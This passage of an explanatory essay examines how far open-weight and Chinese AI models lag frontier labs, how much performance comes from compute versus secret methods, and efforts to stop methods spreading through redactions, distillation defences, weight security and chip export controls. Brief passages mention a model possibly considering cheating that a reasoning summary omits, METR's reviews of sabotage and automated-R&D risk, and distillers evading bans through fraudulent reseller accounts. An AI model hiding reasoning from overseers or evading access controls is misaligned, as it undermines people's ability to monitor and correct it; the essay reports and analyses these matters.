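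Open-weight models may also be weak at ordinary office work. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as analysing data and drafting short reports. Mantell and Stewart report that the closed models did best on well-defined tasks, while the open-weight ones struggled even with those. The test doesn't measure the lag in months, but it supports thezvi's suspicion that benchmark scores overstate how capable some followers' models are.

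### Tuning and test conditions

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 are what one would expect if Zhipu had tuned the model to well-known benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark, it scored 75.3% against 81.0% for GPT-5.5. It scored 41.7% against GPT-5.5's 78.0% on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models translate command-line programs into another programming language and the translations must pass hidden tests. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker on PortBench than Opus 4.6, which contradicts Zhipu's claim about the model's coding.

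Tuning is one possible explanation, but the two tests must also measure different skills, because Claude Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified and trailed it by 17 points on PortBench. A fairer check would compare public and private versions of the same kind of task.

Test conditions can matter as much as the model. In the time-horizon study, researchers gave GPT-5.3 Codex a second try at the tasks it had failed, with a limit of 10 million tokens. The length of task it could complete half the time rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At one doubling every 5.7 months, that increase equals

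log₂(10.5 / 3.1) × 5.7 ≈ 10 months

of progress. Some of the gain may come from the extra attempt rather than the extra tokens. Even so, a study that gave one model a larger budget than another could easily create a lag or hide one.

Researchers try to test models under equal conditions, but this is difficult. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics without a prompt that Zhipu recommends. AISI did not tune its setup for open-weight models, and thinks it slightly underestimated their best performance as a result. Giving models equal token limits also leaves out differences in price. A 100-million-token run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker with $85 could run the DeepSeek model about 70 times. Part of the lag measured with equal token limits might disappear if each model had the same budget in dollars.

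### Leaps that nobody has matched

Researchers can calculate the lag only after a follower has matched the leader. Until then, they know only that it is at least as long as the time that has passed. An average of completed cases therefore leaves out the slowest ones.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI found that it finished in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The open-weight models AISI tested had not matched this advance when it estimated the lag in July. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether later open-weight models would. In a joint evaluation the same month, AISI and CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

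K3 was even further behind at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. It scored 32.2% on the ExploitBench benchmark, against 76.2% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks and K3 in none. The evaluators had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so the public versions would do worse.

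Moonshot has since closed much of this gap. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from 8 December, compares Kimi with Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, on three new ranges with stronger defences. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi completed the full attack on a small corporate network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Ten attempts each are too few to show which model is better, but the results suggest a lag of around four months. If Mythos 5 is at least as capable as Mythos Preview, Moonshot needed about six months to match April's leap.

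Neither model could complete AISI's hardest range. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have both completed it, and how long other developers will take to do the same is unknown.

### Models that developers keep to themselves

All these measurements use the dates when models became available to the public or to selected testers, but developers have working models earlier. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the scores in his comparison sooner with private models. In November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones.

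If *h*ₗ is the time a leader keeps a model before releasing it, and *h*_f is the time the follower keeps its own, then

actual lag = measured lag + *h*ₗ − *h*_f.

If a leader waits three months to release a model and the follower waits one, a measured lag of four months is really six. The true lag is longer than the measured one only if the leader waits longer than the follower. That seems likely at present, since many employees of the two American companies reportedly doubt that their strongest models are safe to release, while a follower can win customers by releasing quickly. But outsiders don't know how far the two lags differ, and Chinese companies may have unreleased models too.

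A model can also improve without a new name. AISI later found that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three, and also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before. An ability may therefore appear after the model's first announcement but before the next public release, so dating it by either event may be inaccurate.

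### What a capability lag says about recipes

The lag between two models includes not only the time a recipe took to travel between their developers, but also the time needed to gather data, build training environments, obtain enough compute, complete a new training run (about three months) and test the model.

Some lags are shorter than three months. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro less than two months after Claude Fable 5.1 and matched its score. Moonshot can hardly have learned the method from that release and then trained a new model from scratch, so it must already have known most of what it needed. It may also have saved time by continuing to train an existing model or by distilling a rival's outputs. A very short lag is therefore better evidence of parallel work than of quick copying.

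A long lag is just as ambiguous, because the developer may not know the method, or may know it but lack the money or chips to use it. thezvi judged Kimi K3's post-training to be closer to the frontier than its pre-training. That pattern could come from a shortage of chips, since pre-training a larger model takes so much compute, or from better-kept secrets about pre-training. A lack of compute cannot explain every delay, because Amazon has ample money and chips and Ergo was still nearly six months behind.

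The length of a lag also doesn't show whether a developer copied a method or discovered it independently. DeepSeek already had part of R1's method, GRPO, before o1 appeared, but R1's lag would have been the same 130 days if DeepSeek had learned the whole method from OpenAI. To measure how fast a recipe spreads, researchers would need to know when the follower first used each method in its own training runs, and developers rarely publish those dates.

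## How much of performance comes from proprietary methods

If a leading developer's advantage comes mostly from compute, keeping its methods secret protects little of that advantage. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to separate the effects of compute and methods in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, using 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They concluded that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, while methods matter much more for smaller models. The frontier figure is good evidence about how the best models improved over those years, but weaker evidence about why one company leads another at any given time.

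### Measuring methods in units of compute

Mertens and colleagues took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning, and adjusted it for lucky guesses. They converted the scores to log-odds, because a score cannot rise above 100% but log-odds have no ceiling. They then fitted this equation:

ln( *y* / (1 − *y*) ) = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *c* + *δ* + *ν* + *ε*

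- *y* is the model's score, and *a* is a constant.
- *c* is the model's training compute, which they calculated as 6 × weights × training tokens. The coefficient *b*, 0.79, is the amount that ten times the compute adds to the log-odds.
- *δ* depends on which of three periods the model came out in. It captures shared progress, meaning what developers in general gained after the first period without using more compute.
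- *ν* depends on the developer. It captures how much better a company's models do than those of small developers with the same compute in the same period. This is the "secret sauce".
- *ε* is whatever the other terms leave unexplained about a particular model.

Dividing any of the last three terms by *b* converts it into a multiple of compute. Shared progress between the first and last periods was 0.69, so it was worth

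10^(0.69 / 0.79) ≈ 7.5 times the compute.

A model that scores 50% has log-odds of 0. Ten times the compute would raise them to 0.79, a score of about 69%. A 7.5-fold gain would add 0.69 and raise the score to about 67%. The same arithmetic puts the other results on one scale:

| Difference | Multiple of compute | Added log-odds | A score of 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared progress, first to last period | 7.5 | 0.69 | 67% |
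| One developer's more efficient models against its less efficient ones (90th and 10th percentiles) | 41 | 1.27 | 78% |
| The most efficient developers against small developers | 61 | 1.41 | 80% |
| Growth in compute between the top models of the first and last periods | 5,000 | 2.92 | 95% |

The differences between developers are large, but the growth in compute was far larger.

### How firm the frontier figure is

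The figure of 80–90% comes from two models. Meta's Llama 2 70B had the highest score in the first period, 30.2%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had the highest in the last, 84.6%. The researchers calculated that compute accounted for 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's. The log-odds of the score rose by 2.5 between the two models. Extra compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3. The remaining −1.3 arises because GPT-4.5 used its compute less efficiently than OpenAI's other models did, whereas Llama 2 was efficient by Meta's standards.

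OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, so Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate. If the true figure were a tenth of that estimate, compute would contribute 2.1 instead of 2.9. The coefficient *b* is also lower, at 0.47, among the 61 largest models from major developers, and using that value would reduce compute's contribution to 1.7. In either case, compute would still be the largest factor, but it would no longer account for the whole improvement.

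The estimate of shared progress is even less stable. It is 7.5-fold for all 809 models, about 2-fold for the 122 from major developers and about 50-fold for the 61 largest. All of the 7.5-fold gain appears between the first and second periods, with none between the second and third.

Below the frontier, methods seem to have greatly reduced the computation needed to train models. Google's Flan-UL2 scored 16.6% after about 10^23.1 arithmetic operations of training. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later scored 18.0% with about 10^21.4. Shared progress and company methods contributed about equally to this 50-fold reduction.

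But Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a model with 15 billion weights and retraining the result on 94 billion tokens, with the larger model as its teacher. The compute figure for Minitron matches the retraining alone:

6 × 4 billion × 94 billion ≈ 10^21.4.

Nvidia had trained the larger model on 8 trillion tokens, which took roughly 10^23.9 operations, more than it took to train Flan-UL2. A rival that learned Nvidia's method would therefore need a suitable teacher model before it could save as much compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) warns that estimates of efficiency often leave out the compute used to train the teacher.

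### Progress over time and a lead over rivals

The frontier comparison covers a period in which the compute behind the top model grew about 5,000-fold. Companies competing at the same time, such as Anthropic and MiniMax, differ much less in compute. A tenfold advantage in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, and a secret method worth 7.5 times the compute would add 0.69. Methods could therefore matter almost as much as compute between two such companies, even though compute accounts for most of the frontier's progress over the whole period.

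OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4. According to Epoch AI, the two models performed similarly, but GPT-5 used about one-fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI is not sure that the difference reflects better methods at OpenAI.

The regression can't settle such comparisons because the dataset contains few models from the companies whose secrets would matter most. It estimates that OpenAI used compute about 10 times as efficiently as small developers, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 550 times. The estimate for Anthropic is almost as uncertain.

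The developer term also misses some of the benefit of secret methods. If a company keeps a method to itself for six months and everyone then adopts it, much of the benefit appears as shared progress. If a company uses a new method in only one of its models, the benefit appears in *ε*. A small developer effect may therefore mean that secret methods are worth little, or that they are valuable but spread quickly. The equation describes the advantage companies had with the secrecy they managed to keep, which could be much smaller than it would have been if nothing had leaked.

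Analysts may also attribute to compute some gains that came from methods. Suppose a leader has ten times a rival's compute, and unrecorded methods that make its compute three times as effective. Its models will perform as if it had 30 times the rival's compute. An analyst who sees only the tenfold difference will conclude that ten times the compute adds 1.17 to the log-odds, when it actually adds 0.79.

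In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) simulated this problem for an earlier set of models. A true rate of progress of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% when better methods went with larger datasets (a correlation of 0.5), and as 93% when they went with smaller datasets (−0.5). The second pattern is also possible, since a company with better methods may need less data to outperform its competitors. Whitfill cautions that the exact numbers depend on the assumptions, but argues that almost any estimate from existing models has this weakness. Mertens and colleagues' developer term removes differences between companies that last throughout the period, but it doesn't correct for cases where a company discovers a better method and then pays for a larger training run to exploit it.

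### From exam questions to agents

The study is less informative about the agents that companies now compete to build. Its data end in March 2025, and it excludes ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because the researchers could not count the compute such models use while answering. The study's top model, GPT-4.5, was already behind the frontier. It scored 137.6 on Epoch AI's general index in February 2025, while o1 had scored 142.7 two months earlier. Mertens and colleagues report that when the reasoning models are included, progress at the frontier appears less dependent on compute, though compute remains the largest factor.

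The formula for compute also leaves out most reinforcement learning. It counts the tokens in a model's training data, but not the millions of attempts that the model generates and learns from afterwards. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in a review of 2025 quoted on Willison's weblog, writes that reinforcement learning used compute that laboratories had meant for pre-training, and that models stayed about the same size while their reinforcement learning runs became much longer.

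Epoch AI's *AI software progress* explains that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on scaling up post-training on a smaller model. GPT-5 still scored over 12 points higher on the index. Compute still matters, and Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more of it again, but GPT-5 shows that a company can gain a great deal by knowing where to use it.

MMLU-Pro also consists of single questions rather than long tasks. Mathematics is somewhat closer to agent work, because developers can check the answers automatically and train on the results. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on a set of hard mathematics problems, shared progress rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold, the gap between a developer's more and less efficient models rose from 41-fold to 186-fold, and company methods mattered somewhat more. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language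 Model Capabilities* (2026) similarly reports that the best score developers could get from a given amount of pre-training compute stayed stable over time for most tasks but kept rising in mathematical reasoning.

There is also some direct evidence that performance in agent work depends on the developer. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that a single general ability accounted for about half of the variation in scores across many benchmarks. A second, much weaker pattern separated models that were good at agent tasks from those that were good at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five models at the agent end were all versions of Claude. This second pattern was only borderline significant, but a similar difference appeared in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's general index by 166 to 164 but trailed it on software engineering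 by 164 to 167. Anthropic evidently has some advantage in agent work that does not show up in general scores.

That advantage could come from good datasets, teacher models or engineering skill rather than a secret algorithm. Mertens and colleagues include all three in their definition of "secret sauce", and these would not all leak together.

### What "algorithmic progress" measures

Researchers usually define algorithmic progress as the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability. A review by Epoch AI collected estimates ranging from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Anson Ho, who wrote the review, guesses 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold. Shared progress in Mertens and colleagues' data comes to roughly 3.5-fold a year, if we spread it evenly between the first and last periods.

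Part of the disagreement is about which models to compare. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the model that has reached each level of ability with the least training compute so far. This is closer to what a follower wants to know, which is how little compute it needs to match an existing model. Mertens and colleagues instead estimate the average gain after accounting for each model's developer, so an unusually efficient company doesn't raise their figure for shared progress.

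The word "algorithmic" is also misleading, because much of the gain probably comes from better data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, illustrates this with nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, and training nanochat costs $73. The essay offers a rough guess at how this 600-fold saving might break down:

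6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithms) × 2.5 (tuning for the hardware) × 8 (better data) = 600.

If that is about right, someone who copied nanochat's code but trained on GPT-2's data would miss an eightfold saving. The essay also argues that reasoning training, tools and interfaces don't fit the definition, since they let models do new things rather than the same things more efficiently. These estimates therefore do worst at capturing the methods most specific to agents.

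### What a copied method is worth without the compute

Ho makes a more general argument about copying in Epoch AI's April 2026 essay on developers that have little compute. A method helps them catch up only if it helps them more than it helps the leaders. Suppose a method is worth *M* times the compute and both sides use it. The ratio of their effective compute is then

(*M* × leader's compute) / (*M* × follower's compute) = leader's compute / follower's compute.

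A tenfold gap between leading laboratories and followers stays tenfold, and Ho doubts that followers can close it by inventing better methods. Laboratories spend most of their compute on experiments, and the richest ones can run the most. OpenAI and Google, for example, developed many of the most important innovations. Ho considers several ways to catch up, and only distillation clearly favours the follower.

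By this argument, copying cannot make up for a large shortage of compute, but it can still help. Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's compute and a secret method equivalent to another 7.5 times, and scores 80% on a test like MMLU-Pro. On Mertens and colleagues' scale, the follower would score about 48% without the method. Copying it would raise that score to about 65% and cut the leader's advantage from 32 points to 15, so about half of the advantage in this example depends on keeping the method secret.

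However, a copied method may be worth less to a developer with little compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, with the older LSTM design. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. If a leader gained 29-fold from such a method and a follower gained 8-fold, a tenfold gap in effective compute would grow to about 36-fold once both adopted it.

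Gundlach and colleagues also tried to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Most of the individual improvements they tested raised efficiency less than twofold, and their effects overlapped. Combined with the move to the Transformer, these improvements raised efficiency 7.9-fold in small models, whereas multiplying the separate gains would predict 21.7-fold. By extrapolating to larger models, the team could account for a 3,360-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the move from LSTMs to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

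Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and DeepMind published the better balance between model size and training data in 2022. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the most valuable methods of that decade were available to anyone, and the companies with the most compute gained the most from them. But they extrapolated to 10^23 operations from experiments that used at most about 10^18. They also did not test post-training, where companies now keep many of their methods secret.

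### When one method outweighs the average

The best argument for guarding methods is that averages over hundreds of models can hide a breakthrough such as reasoning training. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Ho and Arden Berg, 2025) fits a curve relating the pre-training compute of OpenAI's models to their scores, then uses it to estimate how much pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, it would have needed about nine times as much, though reasoning training had probably added less than 20% to the model's compute. Other tests and pairs of models gave results between 1 and 100 times, with a central estimate of about 10.

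This single method contributed about as much as all the shared progress that Mertens and colleagues measured, though the comparison is loose because the two studies used different tests. Reasoning models also do better when they think for longer as they answer. Longer thinking accounted for roughly half of the gain in the Claude models that Ho and Berg examined. They found essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks they checked.

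Progress on Epoch AI's index sped up at around the same time, from 6 points a year, the rate for the best models without reasoning training, to 14 points a year. Reasoning training may not fully explain the change, since Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* dates it to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1.

Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a company would need about 20 months to grow its compute tenfold, so a method that gives a tenfold gain is worth about that much time. But rivals matched o1 in mathematics after about four months. The value of keeping a method secret depends on how long it stays secret as well as on how much it improves the model. Ho accepts that another breakthrough like o1 could let a developer with little compute catch up, but points out that o1 came from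 OpenAI, which has a great deal of compute.

There may have been another breakthrough in 2026. Anthropic (2026) describes "a striking leap" in scores over Claude Opus 4.6 in its April system card for Claude Mythos Preview. thezvi's *Claude Mythos #3* quotes Anthropic as attributing the gains it can identify to human research and withholding the details as "research-sensitive". It also cites an analysis by Ramez Naam, who found that Mythos broke Anthropic's own trend but was not an acceleration once other companies' models were included. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Anthropic found something its rivals lacked or caught up with something they already knew.

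## Measures taken to keep methods in, and what followed

Anthropic's refusal to explain how it improved Claude Mythos Preview is one of many attempts to keep methods from spreading. Companies have withheld papers, limited access to their models and tightened security, and the US government has made public accusations and restricted chips. Each attempt is a rough natural experiment, because it made it harder for methods to spread in one way, and rivals then kept up or fell behind. But none had a control group, and other things usually changed at the same time.

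### Withholding papers and evidence

OpenAI published a detailed paper on GPT-3 in 2020. Its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. In July 2023 SemiAnalysis published what it said were GPT-4's main details, which OpenAI did not confirm. Google announced Gemini Ultra, which it said beat GPT-4 on most tests, about nine months after GPT-4's release. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus 12 months after GPT-4, and Meta released Llama 3.1 405B 16 months after it.

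That is not clearly a longer lead than OpenAI had with GPT-3, which it described in a detailed paper and which DeepMind surpassed after 7 months and Meta matched after 23. However, ChatGPT's success in late 2022 had persuaded companies to spend far more on such models, and Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI. Both may have helped rivals catch up, and they might have done so even sooner if OpenAI had published the method.

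In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter review and a six-month delay before publishing "strategic" papers on generative AI. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was among the leading models that November, but Google also had plenty of compute, so the model's success is weak evidence that the delay helped.

A delay protects a method only until someone else discovers it. Cottier's estimate for GPT-3 was that another developer would have needed about six months. If rivals take six months on average, with the same chance of success each month, the expected protection from a six-month delay is

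6 × (1 − *e*⁻¹) ≈ 3.8 months.

The Financial Times also linked the new rules to some departures. Researchers who leave to publish take tacit knowledge with them, so restricting publication can cause methods to spread through departures instead.

In 2026 Anthropic also limited what outside evaluators could publish about it. METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of frontier models, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

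According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential details that might help competitors move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted evidence. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

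Outsiders still cannot check whether "about twice" is the best reading of the evidence. Lorica notes that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had a private version of the risk report and other data that the public cannot examine.

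An earlier review, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, involved a much smaller restriction. METR (2026) received a version that included five passages Anthropic had removed from the public version. The difference between the two reviews is weak evidence of growing secrecy, because a study of how a company does research involves more trade secrets than a study of sabotage.

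It is too early to know whether the November redactions slowed any rival. But Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusion, so competitors now know that AI assistance probably speeds up research a great deal. That could encourage them to invest in the same approach, even without the details.

### Limiting access to models

OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, but DeepSeek and Moonshot still caught up in about four months. Both companies may have started work before o1 appeared, however, and US agencies allege that DeepSeek was already distilling American models by late 2024. DeepSeek then released R1 with its reasoning visible, which gave other developers a legitimate source of reasoning records, so they had less need for OpenAI's.

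Hiding the reasoning also led distillers to look for substitutes, such as asking Claude to explain an answer it had already given. Such an explanation may differ from the steps the model took, so hiding the reasoning can make distillers' records less useful even when it doesn't stop them from collecting those records.

Showing only summaries of a model's reasoning also hinders people who study whether models are safe. An outside researcher who sees only a summary cannot tell whether the model considered cheating but the summary omitted it. METR (2026) received access with visible reasoning for ten business days to assess Claude Mythos 5.1, but most researchers have no such arrangement.

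Companies have also refused customers from particular countries. OpenAI began blocking access to its API from China in July 2024, and Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu AI responded by offering to help its customers switch to their own models. Anthropic's ban on sales to China also covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, but resellers helped distillers get around it. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of other customers.

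When Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. A ban therefore adds expense and inconvenience for a determined company, while an ordinary programmer in China may lose access. Anthropic has also tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because these were the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Genuine users in these groups now have to pass the same checks.

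The best sign that such defences can work appeared in late November 2026. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story in The Business Times based on unnamed sources, reports that Zhipu AI had planned to release GLM-5.5 that month but was behind schedule. One source attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) relays a claim by a person familiar with Moonshot that safeguards had slowed its work too.

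These accounts are credible but don't show how much of the delay the safeguards caused. GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion weights, four times as many as the model behind its predecessor, and a training run of that size can be late for many reasons. A company may prefer to blame foreign restrictions rather than its own engineering. On 23 November Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which uses the existing 750-billion-weight model with a new design. According to The Business Times, Zhipu says GLM-5.4 performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion weights. If so, the company found another way to make progress while its larger model was late.

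Constantin reports that Moonshot also switched to distilling models from Google and Meta, whose latest releases were attractive substitutes, once OpenAI's and Anthropic's models became harder to copy. A company therefore gains less from protecting its model's outputs if a competitor leaves those of a comparable model exposed.

The strictest limit on access is to keep a model inside the company or offer it only to selected users. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before releasing it to the public. Outsiders cannot distil a model they cannot use, and Anthropic reported no attempts to distil Mythos. Yet Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched Mythos 5 at hacking about four months after Mythos 5 appeared. Kimi's developer, Moonshot, may have learned from other models' outputs or developed the skill itself. Either way, restricting Mythos did not keep its level of hacking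 ability exclusive for long.

A developer that restricts the release of its best model gives up revenue, and its customers do without that model. Programmers who could use it to find and repair flaws in their software may also have to wait. Independent researchers lose the chance to study the strongest systems. Lorica points out that even METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's unreleased models.

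### Guarding weights and guarding methods

Companies also try to prevent theft. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from bribing an employee to attacking the hardware. They defined five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand the most capable state attackers. Among other measures, they recommended keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them and tightly controlling the programs that use them.

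The size of the file helps the defender. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which would take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. If a company limits the data leaving its protected computers to one megabyte per second, copying the weights would take

2.8 × 10¹² / 10⁶ = 2.8 million seconds ≈ 32 days.

A monitoring system has a good chance of detecting a transfer that lasts a month. But a 20-page description of a training method contains perhaps 60 kilobytes of text, which would take less than a tenth of a second to transfer. An employee could also photograph the pages or remember the main points.

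Methods are even harder to protect because engineers have to know a method to use it, whereas they can run experiments on a model through a controlled program without copying its weights. A company can divide the knowledge among teams, so that the people who build graders do not know the pre-training settings. But this would slow its research, since people fix a failing run by comparing information from different parts of the training recipe. The American atomic bomb project divided knowledge this way, and Klaus Fuchs still passed on a detailed description of the bomb.

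In a more recent case, the Justice Department charged a former Google engineer in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). According to the indictment, the engineer, Linwei Ding, pasted material from Google's files into a note-taking program, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. He did this for about a year before Google noticed, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. The files concerned Google's chips and the software that coordinates them, which belong to the infrastructure layer of a recipe. The case shows that a patient insider can evade controls, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens, because undiscovered thefts leave no record.

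Some parts of a training recipe are large enough to be guarded the way model weights are. Microsoft's 265,617 coding environments would fill about 27 terabytes if each were only 100 megabytes. A thief who got only the written method would still have to build a similar collection. Security is therefore likely to protect data and graders better than algorithms and settings.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted an export control on the weights of certain advanced closed models in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally removed most of it, including the control on weights, in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Since BIS never enforced the control, there is no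 evidence of what it would have achieved.

### Accusations, blacklists and proposed laws

In April 2026, the White House accused foreign companies of distillation, and its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, promised to share intelligence about their tactics with American developers and help them build defences, Axios reports. On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI followed with a joint advisory, AA26-251A (WaterISAC, *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026).

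According to CyberScoop, the agencies wrote that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' development strategy. The public evidence does not support so strong a claim. Even Wildeford and Bearman, who argue in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that the government should punish distillers, accept that nobody knows how much capability distillation transfers. The agencies were more cautious about the Chinese state, writing only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

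The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies list which American models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests. The agencies warn that operators automatically switch to another route when a provider blocks one. They advise providers to share intelligence and to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. A distiller would then have to find the altered answers, which is easier for bug fixes, because it can test them, than for essays or plans.

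The Next Web objects that customers wrongly suspected by the provider would get worse answers and have no way to find out. These customers could outnumber the distillers. If one account in a thousand belonged to a distiller, a detector that caught 95% of distillers and wrongly flagged 0.5% of other accounts would flag 950 distillers and 4,995 ordinary customers among a million accounts. About 84% of those receiving altered answers would be innocent.

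The safeguards that reportedly slowed Zhipu and Moonshot became more effective in the months after the advisory, but the advisory didn't necessarily cause the improvement, since Anthropic had already described many of its own defences in February. Buying other people's saved conversations with a model also remained possible. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, points out that this is harder to stop than direct attacks. The seller need not have any contact with the model's developer.

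Martindale reports that China warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. Just Security expects retaliation against American AI companies to have little effect because they sell little in China. It considers limits on critical minerals, which China has used before, a more serious threat.

The US government can also put a company on the Entity List, which requires suppliers to get a licence before selling it American technology. BIS listed Zhipu in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. Zhipu has since released several models only a few months behind the frontier, so the listing didn't stop its progress, though it may have slowed the company and raised its costs. Zhipu has also partly opened a data centre that uses Chinese chips, according to Constantin. Other listed companies have created new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks, according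 to the research firm Kharon, cited by Just Security.

The US House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips over the internet, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. Just Security cites a proposal to make it a crime to deliberately distil a model in breach of its provider's terms. Such a law would be hard to enforce against people in China, but it might deter resellers in countries that cooperate with the United States.

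### Limiting the chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and Chinese developers have repeatedly found ways around the limits. Just Security lists stockpiling, smuggling, using front companies and renting computers in other countries. Some developers carried their training data to data centres in Southeast Asia. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed its approach to some chip sales to China, but by May BIS (2026) was reminding exporters that companies with headquarters in China need licences for advanced chips wherever they operate.

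Renting was still possible because the customer never takes possession of a chip. A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says it should prevent companies from using remote access to evade the limits on shipments. Morrison Foerster explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. Data centres that were already doing this have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American companies.

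The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each value it processes. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit values, so the threshold corresponds to

12,000,000 / (1,979 × 8) ≈ 758 H100 chips.

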